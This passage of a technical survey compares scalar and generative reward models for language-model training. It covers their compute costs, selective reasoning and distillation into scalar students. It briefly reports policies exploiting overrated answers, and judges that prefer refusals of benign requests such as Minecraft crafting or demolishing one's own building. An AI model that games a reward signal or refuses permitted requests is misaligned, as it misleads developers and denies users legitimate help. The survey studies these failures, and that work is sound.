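An ordinary scalar model mostly avoids the problems in this section. It scores each answer separately, rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, and has no text to extract a verdict from. But when its score is wrong, running it again gives the same score. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a baker needs a quarter of a pound of butter for each dozen croissants and makes 28 dozen, which takes 7 pounds. The scalar model gave 0.9999 to a solution with the answer 28 pounds. It also gave 0.04 to a correct solution to a weight-loss problem.

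Errors that repeat are usually worse for training than random ones, which partly cancel out. Suppose a judge picks the better of two similar answers 60% of the time and errs at random. Over 1,000 such pairs, it favors the better answer about 600 times and the worse one about 400, so on balance training moves in the right direction. A scalar model that always misjudges this kind of answer favors the worse one all 1,000 times.

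Generative judges make repeated errors too, as the cue experiments showed, and averaging doesn't remove them. A vote over many rationales finds the verdict the judge usually gives, which may be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures how well a judge agrees with itself separately from how well it agrees with people.

Whether a scalar or a generative model makes fewer errors overall depends on the material. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the scalar model ranked familiar answers better than the generative one. On RM-Bench's hard items, where style favors the worse answer, the scalar model was right 61.6% of the time and the generative model 75.9%. The scalar model was slightly ahead on PPE Correctness.

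A generative judge's noise can also serve as a warning. If the verdict changes when a developer reruns the judge or swaps the order of the answers, the developer can send the pair to a person or leave it out of training. Rerunning the scalar model on the croissant problem would give no such warning, because it would return 0.9999 again.

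## How much compute does the written reasoning take?

Writing even a single rationale takes far longer than producing a scalar score. Several remedies for a noisy judge, such as voting over many rationales or judging each pair in both orders, multiply the amount of text the judge has to write.

### One pass or a thousand

A scalar reward model reads the request and the answer in one pass through the network. It can process all the tokens at the same time because the whole text already exists. A generative judge reads the same text and then writes a rationale, in which each new token depends on the ones before it. A rationale of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 further passes, one after another.

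Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use a common approximation for the arithmetic:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A judge with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token rationale. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so if the request and answer together also come to 1,000 tokens, the rationale roughly doubles the total.

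The waiting time grows much faster. For every pass, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, about 16 gigabytes for an 8B model at the usual precision. The judge can read all 1,000 tokens with one fetch, but it needs a new fetch for each token it writes. An NVIDIA A100 chip, which moves about 2 terabytes per second, needs at least 8 milliseconds per fetch, or 8 seconds for a 1,000-token rationale, and most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle during that time.

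*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 8B judge took 0.12 seconds to choose between two answers with a single token and 27 seconds when it reasoned first, about 230 times as long. The arithmetic can't have grown nearly that much. Inputs on one of its benchmarks averaged about 1,000 tokens, and input and output together were limited to 8,192, so reasoning could require at most about eight times the arithmetic in an average case.

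A server can reduce the waste by judging many answers at once, since each fetch of the model's weights then produces one token for every answer. But it needs memory for each unfinished rationale, and GRPO can't compute a group's advantages until the slowest judgment is finished.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained the RLBFF models to judge answers by a stated principle, estimate that their generative model is about 100 times slower than their scalar one, taking over 10 seconds per task compared with less than 0.1. It is slower even though it has 32 billion parameters to the scalar model's 70 billion, and so does less than half as much arithmetic per token. The generative model was more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but not on PrincipleBench. Because generative models need so much compute, the team compared training datasets using scalar models and trained a generative model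 only on the best dataset.

### A budget for one training step

Suppose a training step uses 128 prompts with 8 answers each, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens about every answer. The judge then writes 128 × 8 × 1,000 = 1,024,000 tokens per step. A length of 1,000 tokens is realistic, since the longest type of rationale that Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested averaged 982. If the policy's answers average 500 tokens, the judge writes twice as many tokens as the policy.

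Comparing every pair of answers takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons per prompt, or 3,584 in all.

| Way of judging | Judgments per step | Tokens the judge writes |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer once | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Each answer, four votes | 4,096 | 4.1 million |
| Every pair once | 3,584 | 3.6 million |
| Every pair in both orders | 7,168 | 7.2 million |
| Every pair once, four votes | 14,336 | 14.3 million |

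With an 8B judge, the first row takes about 16 quadrillion operations and the last about 230 quadrillion, not counting the operations used to read the input. Comparing every pair once takes 3.5 times as many judgments as scoring each answer, and doing so in both orders takes 7 times as many. The slowdown of about six times that Liu and colleagues saw with pairwise judges falls within this range. Comparing each answer only with its neighbors in a ring, as the Gnani.AI team did, would take 8 judgments per prompt, the same number as scoring each answer.

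Even the cheapest row produces roughly 750,000 words of reasoning per step, more than the whole of *War and Peace*.

### What one experiment used

Liu and colleagues trained each policy on four machines with eight A100s apiece and ran the reasoning judge on another four. A run took about 120 hours, so the judge's machines doubled the total from 3,840 GPU-hours to 7,680. These figures include all the hardware the team reserved, though some of it may have been idle part of the time. Because of the compute required, the team trained no reasoning judge larger than 8 billion parameters.

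Training the judge took additional compute. The reinforcement learning stage ran on 32 GPUs at about 20 hours per 100 steps, and the best versions appeared after 100 to 200 steps. That is about 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours, although a developer can reuse the finished judge in later runs.

### Checking solutions or writing more of them

Compute spent on rationales could go to something else. On problems with a definite answer, one alternative is majority voting, in which a model solves the problem many times and the most common answer wins. Singhi and colleagues compared this with Best-of-N, using a generative verifier that averages several checks of each solution. The same model, or a fine-tuned version of it, did the solving and the checking. They measured the cost in units of one solution:

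cost = S × (1 + λ × V)

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. For the fine-tuned verifiers, λ was 2. Generating a solution and checking it 32 times therefore takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much compute as generating it alone, so the compute used for 4 checked solutions could instead generate 260 unchecked ones to vote over.

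Earlier comparisons of verification and majority voting gave both methods the same number of solutions and ignored the compute used for checking. Verification looks efficient by that measure. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, it matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, verification needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. They used 128 problems, so that is at most about five more solved. But voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions per problem, so only verification could make good use of more compute.

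The pattern was similar with other models and tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model.

| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Compute to beat voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
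| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted verifier | GPQA Diamond | Not stated | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |

The tests were small, so the exact sizes of the gains mean little. On the 64 GPQA questions, for example, a gain of 2.5% is less than two questions. Still, voting was the better use of a small compute budget every time.

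Verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the most difficult MATH questions. A fine-tuned verifier matched a prompted one with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute, so better verifiers could make verification a better use of compute. As the budget grew, the best number of solutions rose roughly as compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as compute to the power 0.39. Ten times the compute would therefore call for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

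The later *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiers while the solution is still being written. The solver proposes one step at a time, then keeps it or tries another based on two scores, which estimate whether the step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to a right answer. A majority vote over several finished solutions then decides the answer. On average, this was more accurate than the alternatives tested, including plain voting, and the solver wrote fewer tokens. But these verifiers write no rationales, so the result doesn't reduce the compute needed for written checking. The token count also leaves out the verifiers' computation, which matters because in the main experiments each verifier had 7 billion parameters and the solver only 1.5 billion.

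All these experiments chose among finished or partial solutions and did not train a policy. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly. Responses to open-ended requests, such as condolence letters, don't match this way, so the lower-compute alternative to a rationale for them is usually a scalar score.

### Reasoning only about uncertain cases

Many comparisons are easy enough to settle without written reasoning, so several teams start with a fast judgment and generate reasoning only when that judgment seems unreliable.

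In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to compare two answers in a single pass and to estimate how much each pair differs from its training data. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, DeepSeek-R1 reasons about the pair and decides instead. A pair isn't sent to DeepSeek-R1 just because the two answers are close in quality. If two answers to a familiar kind of question are about equally good, people would disagree about them too, and more reasoning might not help.

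On RewardBench, the fast model was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 only the most unfamiliar 42.5% of pairs gave 91.6% accuracy and reduced the time from 1,113 seconds to 609. Sending it the same number of pairs at random gave 89.1%. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of pairs closed less of the gap between the two models, giving 81.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the fast model and 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1.

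When the team trained policies, only 9.0% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1 at the same threshold, presumably because the policy's answers were closer to the fast model's training data than the benchmarks were. At the lowest threshold, 18.3% did, and the resulting policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on an earlier version of Arena-Hard, against 28.1% for a policy trained with the fast model alone. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

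Wu and colleagues use one model to judge both with and without written reasoning. The model first calculates the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its next token. A program then checks how far apart they are and how much probability went to other tokens. If confidence is low, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model begins to reason. The paper's formula requires both checks to show low confidence. However, the reported savings fit better with a rule in which either check is enough, because using both checks saved fewer tokens than using only one.

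The 8B version averaged 84.3% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 84.2% when it always reasoned and 77.6% when it never did. It wrote 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned, with a reduction of 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on the difficult pairs in JudgeBench. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same Qwen3 8B, averaged 83.2% without writing anything. It had learned from about 20 million preference annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples. A developer may therefore be able to replace some of the reasoning with much more training data.

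In Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *CAMEL*, a 14B judge gives a verdict, reflects if necessary, and then gives a second verdict. The trigger is the margin between the two possible verdicts:

margin = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

The judge reflects if the margin is below 5, so it skips reflection only when it gives an answer a probability of about 99.3% or more. In one case, a user asked how to build a weapon in Minecraft. The judge first preferred a refusal to crafting instructions, with a margin of only 0.13. It then reflected, wrote that the request was about a game, and changed its verdict.

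CAMEL averaged 81.1% on the same three benchmarks. It averaged 76.8% when it never reflected, and reached the paper's headline figure of 82.9% only when it reflected on every pair. With the threshold at 5, it wrote an average of 298 tokens on RewardBench and 505 on RM-Bench, compared with about 900 and 1,100 for a 32B version of RM-R1.

The comparison with 76.8% overstates the value of reflection, because CAMEL's reinforcement learning didn't train the first verdict directly. When Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same 14B model to give only a verdict, it averaged 79.2%. On RM-Bench it scored 83.5%, higher than CAMEL's 81.9% with selective reflection. Reflection helped most clearly on JudgeBench, where CAMEL scored 69.1% and the verdict-only model 62.9%.

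| Method | Accuracy: never reasons / selective / always reasons | Verdicts without a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 for unfamiliar pairs (RewardBench) | 87.3% / 91.6% / 92.3% | 57.5% |
| Fast-slow model, 8B (three benchmarks) | 77.6% / 84.3% / 84.2% | 38.9% |
| CAMEL (three benchmarks) | 76.8% / 81.1% / 82.9% | 67.3%, 58.7% and 33.9% |

### The rewards left without reasons

Selective reasoning saves compute by skipping written reasons when the fast judgment seems reliable. The fast-slow model gave 5,687 verdicts without reasoning. Of these, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of them. CAMEL's confident verdicts were wrong 3.0% of the time on RewardBench, 12.5% on RM-Bench and 22.9% on JudgeBench. Reflection would have corrected 385 of the 877 errors on RM-Bench.

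The fast-slow model skipped reasoning on 60% of RM-Bench's safety pairs, compared with 33% of chat pairs and 27% of code pairs. Its fast verdicts on safety were 93.1% accurate, so skipping the reasoning reduces accuracy only slightly. But it leaves most safety pairs without a rationale, and a developer may particularly want to know why a model was rewarded for answering or refusing a dangerous request.

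Policy training could make the gap more serious. If the fast judgment confidently overrates some kind of answer, a policy can learn to produce it, and none of the resulting rewards will have a rationale. The log will also give a distorted picture of the judge because it contains rationales only for uncertain cases. If a developer tracks the share of rationales that mention formatting, that share could change simply because the judge has become more or less confident.

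Some rewards will be only partly explained. Xu and colleagues had the policy write four answers to each prompt, so each answer's reward depended on three comparisons. If a random 18.3% of comparisons had a rationale, about 45% of answers would have at least one, but fewer than 1% would have all three. In practice, the uncertain comparisons probably cluster on certain prompts.

A developer could ask for rationales on a random sample of the confident cases. In the budget above, sampling 5% of the answers would add about 51,000 tokens per step. But the judge would write these rationales after the reward was set, so they couldn't have influenced it. They would be most useful when they led to a different verdict, which would flag a possible error. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the verdict was right. For example, in one of CAMEL's confident mistakes, a user asks how best to destroy an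 old building on their own property, and the judge prefers a refusal to sensible advice about permits and asbestos. When Zhu and colleagues made it reflect anyway, it defended the refusal.

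## What is lost when a reasoning judge is distilled into a scalar model?

When writing a rationale for every reward would take too much compute, a developer can have a reasoning judge, called the teacher, score a large set of answers in advance. A model that takes less compute to run, called the student, learns to give the same scores without writing reasons, and then supplies the rewards when the policy trains. This process, known as distillation, requires the judge to reason only during the initial labeling, but the rewards the policy receives no longer come with written reasons.

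### What the student receives

In an invented example, a teacher model reads a condolence note, writes "Sincere, but the offer of help is vague", and gives it 7 out of 10. The developer can pass this judgment on to the scalar model in several forms.

| Signal | What the student learns from | What survives of the teacher's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | This note is better than another one | Only which note won |
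| Score | 7 | How good the note is overall |
| Distribution over scores | 6, 7 and 8 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | How good the note is and how sure the teacher was |
| Score for each criterion | Sincerity 9, specific help 5 | Where the note lost points, but not why |
| Rationale and score | The written sentence and the 7 | The stated reason |

A student model trained only on a judge's labels or scores can reproduce them without using the judge's criteria. For example, if short notes in the training data usually offered little help, the student could predict a 5 from a note's length, even though the judge gave the 5 because the note offered specific help.

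### Matching a distribution

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, distilled a judge of AI-generated images. The teacher, a 27B vision-language model, reasons about an image and then assigns probabilities to scores from 1 to 5. It does this for four criteria: how well the image matches the request, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The 9B student sees the same request and image but not the reasoning, and training minimizes

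loss = KL( q_teacher(s | x, d, v) ‖ q_student(s | x, d) )

Here x is the request and image, d is the criterion, v is the teacher's rationale and s is a possible score. The loss is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The student's expected score becomes the reward.

The rationale v appears only on the teacher's side. If the teacher could write several rationales that lead to different distributions, the student can't match all of those distributions, and it minimizes the loss by matching their average. So even a perfect student's score may not correspond to any single rationale.

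The team tested the models on pairs of images made from the same prompt and counted how often each model ranked the two images in the same order as people did.

| Model | Reasons before scoring | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | Yes | 89.6% |
| 9B student | No | 88.6% |
| 9B model trained like the teacher | Yes | 84.0% |
| 9B model that learned to reason with the teacher's guidance | Yes | 83.1% |
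| 9B model trained directly on human scores | No | 74.6% |

The student writes one token per judgment, while the 9B reasoning models write about 750. The student was also more accurate, so it may be easier for a small model to learn a larger model's conclusions than to reach them by reasoning.

The teacher was wrong on 10.4% of pairs and the student on 11.4%, but we can't tell much from this one-point difference about how often they disagree. They would disagree on only 1% of pairs if the student repeated all the teacher's mistakes, but on about 22% if their mistakes never overlapped. In the second case, the teacher's rationale for each of those pairs would support the image that the student rejected.

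Jin and colleagues then used the student to train an image generator. Because the student computes its score directly from the image, the training algorithm can calculate which small changes to the image would raise the score and adjust the generator to make them. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, professional annotators judged the trained generator's image better than the original generator's more often than they judged it worse, by 41.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the student's rewards improved the images, but it doesn't show what distillation lost, because the team didn't train a generator on the teacher's own scores.

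### Learning the label from the style

A student that receives only preference labels can learn something quite different from what the teacher judged. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the teacher for a 3B scalar model trained on 10,000 prompts. (They also used Qwen3-14B as a teacher, with its thinking mode off, so neither teacher was a judge trained to reason at length.) They tested the student on RM-Bench, where style favors the better answer on easy items and the worse answer on hard ones.

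| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the teacher | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 |
| Student trained on labels only | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| Student trained with the full method | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 |

The student trained on labels beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on easy items but chose the wrong answer on 86% of hard ones, so it must have relied heavily on style. On an easy item, GPT-4o might choose an answer because its code works, while the student chooses the same answer because of its formatting. GPT-4o's explanation would then not describe why the student made that choice.

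Distillation was only part of the cause. The training answers came from four models of different ability, and the better answers may often have looked different from the worse ones. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained the same kind of student on existing pairs with trusted labels, it scored 43.2% on the hard items.

The full method draws three more signals from the teacher. One is the size of the preference:

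loss = ((r_A − r_B) − (s_A − s_B))²

where r is the student's score and s is the teacher's. If the teacher gives A an 8 and B a 5, the loss is zero only when the student's scores are also 3 points apart.

The teacher also explains what is wrong with a rejected answer and corrects it with as few changes as possible. In one example, the rejected answer uses `L[0]` to get the last element of a Python list, and the corrected one uses `L[-1]`. The answers are otherwise identical, so the student can't use length or formatting to distinguish them. The student is never given the teacher's explanation, but the correction reflects part of it, and a developer can inspect these pairs before training.

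Finally, the student practices writing the teacher's answers, which is meant to preserve its general understanding of language. With all three additions, the student's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 70.3% to 79.5%, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4o. The corrected answers contributed the most, 4.1 points. On the pairs with trusted labels, though, the full method didn't improve results on RM-Bench's hard items, where accuracy was 42.0%.

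Zhou and colleagues also trained policies against both students. With GRPO and one set of prompts, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, was 20.1% for the policy trained with the full method's student and 17.9% for the policy trained with the labels-only student. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the grader, so part of the difference may reflect closer imitation of its preferences.

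### Turning three grades into a number

The shopping site Taobao uses a language model to recommend products and write short explanations of its recommendations. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that first assesses each explanation separately on qualities such as factuality, timeliness and attractiveness. A "senior reviewer" model then combines the assessments into a single grade: Superior, Average or Bad. A serious fault in any one quality makes the grade Bad.

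This process is too slow for reinforcement learning, and three grades are too coarse. In a step called Judge-as-a-Reward, the team copied the judge and replaced the layer that writes text with one that outputs a number from 0 to 1. For each Superior or Average explanation y, the new model learns from

loss = −log( e^f(y) / (e^f(y) + Σ e^f(y′)) )

where f is the model's score and the sum covers the explanations y′ with lower grades. The loss falls as y's score rises above theirs.

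The formula never compares two explanations with the same grade, so if the reward model gives one Superior explanation 0.9 and another 0.8, the teacher's grades don't explain the difference. But if every explanation in a GRPO group is Superior, these differences alone determine which ones training reinforces. A developer who read the judge's rationales to find a reason for the difference might find that both end in "Superior".

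The finer scores still helped. Human annotators rated 40.7% of the resulting policy's explanations as high quality, compared with 37.6% when the reward model had learned from each grade separately. The team also used both methods to train the model that predicts which kinds of product a user will want. Its hit rate was 32.6% with the new method and 31.2% with separate grades. The description of this step doesn't include figures for the reward model's speed or its agreement with the judge. The judge's own decisions about whether an explanation was Superior matched those of human annotators only 70.1% of the time.

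### A separate score for each criterion

In *RoboAlign-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) distill an 8B reasoning model into a student with 98 million parameters. Both judge videos, generated by a policy, of robots carrying out instructions such as closing a drawer. The teacher takes about 2.8 seconds per video and the student takes 0.02 seconds. The student gives six scores, including one for completing the task and one for realistic contact between the robot and objects. The correlation between its scores and the teacher's was 0.88.

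A version of the student given only the instruction, without the video, reached a correlation of 0.52, probably because some tasks are harder to show convincingly than others. Predicting these differences between tasks doesn't help in GRPO, which compares videos made for the same instruction. Some of the student's 0.88 correlation may reflect these differences, so it could be worse at ranking videos within a group than 0.88 suggests.

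With six scores, a developer can see when a video did badly on contact and well on everything else. But the contact score comes with no more explanation than a single overall score would. Neither this project nor Z-Reward compared its student with one trained to give only an overall score, so it's unclear whether separate scores also make a student more accurate or harder to exploit.

### Passing on the rationale too

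RationalRewards, the image judge discussed earlier, learns to write the teacher's rationales as well as its scores. Wang and colleagues had data showing which of two images people preferred, but not why. They treated the missing rationale z as a hidden variable and derived a lower bound on the probability of people's choices:

log P(y | x) ≥ average of log P(y | x, z) − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x) )

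Here x is the request and the two images, y is the preferred image, and q is the teacher, which knows y when it writes the rationale z. The first term is high when the rationale makes the preference easy to predict, which is why the researchers discarded rationales that didn't reveal the winner. The second is small when a student that doesn't know y would write much the same rationale, so they trained the student to imitate the rationales they had kept.

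The student model judged images much better when its teacher had been told which image people preferred. On one test of image editing, the 32B teacher agreed with people 76.3% of the time when it judged unaided. An 8B student trained by ordinary distillation from this teacher reached 62.8%. RationalRewards, also 8B but trained with a teacher that had been told the preferred image, reached 80.1%. It could beat its teacher because it had also learned from human choices.

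RationalRewards is smaller than its teacher but still has to write a critique of every image, so it loses most of the speed that a scalar student would have. But the developer can read each critique, which comes from the same model that gave the reward. LatentRM, by Lee and colleagues, also keeps a written rationale, which the model generates and its scalar head takes as input.

### A reason for somebody else's score

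A scalar student writes no rationales, so the only ones available are the teacher's. They can help check the teacher's labels before the student is trained on those labels, but they don't always explain even the teacher's own scores. In Z-Reward, the researchers trained the teacher's scores directly as well as through its reasoning. They acknowledge that this sometimes leaves a score only weakly connected to the reasoning, though they think such cases are a minority.

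The student may then score answers on yet another basis, and average agreement can hide the cases where this matters most. In another invented example, a teacher and a student each classify 10,000 ordinary answers as good or not good, and agree on 95% of them.

| Answers | Number | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's highest-scoring answers | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All others | 9,600 | 300 | 97% |
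| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

Disagreements between the student and the judge naturally concentrate among the highest-scoring answers. An answer can score very high because it is very good or because the student overrates it, so choosing the highest scores also selects for the student's mistakes.

Training makes answers like those at the top more common. If they come to make up 80% of what the policy writes, and the rates in the table stay the same, agreement falls to

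0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 97% ≈ 59%

even though neither model has changed. A developer who asked the teacher to explain these rewards would often get an explanation of why the answer was bad.

### Checking the student during training

Rerunning the teacher on a sample of answers would reveal this drift if the sample came from the highest-scoring group. In the example, 200 answers drawn at random from the original 10,000 would contain about 10 disagreements, while 200 from the highest-scoring group would contain about 100. The teacher's rationales for those 100 could then show what the student's scores miss.

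Wu and colleagues retrained their student at intervals during the policy's training, using the teacher's scores for new robot videos. The final policy's videos scored 8.52 out of 10, compared with 8.09 when the student had learned from the teacher only once. The teacher gave these final scores, so the result shows that the policy stayed closer to the teacher's criteria. It doesn't show whether people would see a difference, and retraining can't correct for videos that the teacher and student both overrate.

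A developer can also track the gap throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for questions with known answers, using all 25,600 answers that a policy wrote in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. For open-ended requests, the teacher's scores would have to replace the answer key, so the gap would measure the student's disagreement with the teacher instead of its error. Jin and colleagues published curves of their student's scores rising during training, but not the teacher's scores for the same images, so readers can't tell whether the two diverged.

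Sending a distilled model's unfamiliar pairs to a reasoning judge would give at least those rewards a rationale of their own. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of routing with a fast model trained on human preferences, not by a teacher. With 26.7% of RM-Bench pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 73.5% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. On the hard items, where style is misleading, the scores were 56.9% and 54.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9%. Evidently, many of the pairs on which style misled the fast model were not identified as unfamiliar, so they were not sent to the judge. A distilled student that had learned to reward style could have the same problem, and the answers it most overrated might never be sent to the judge.
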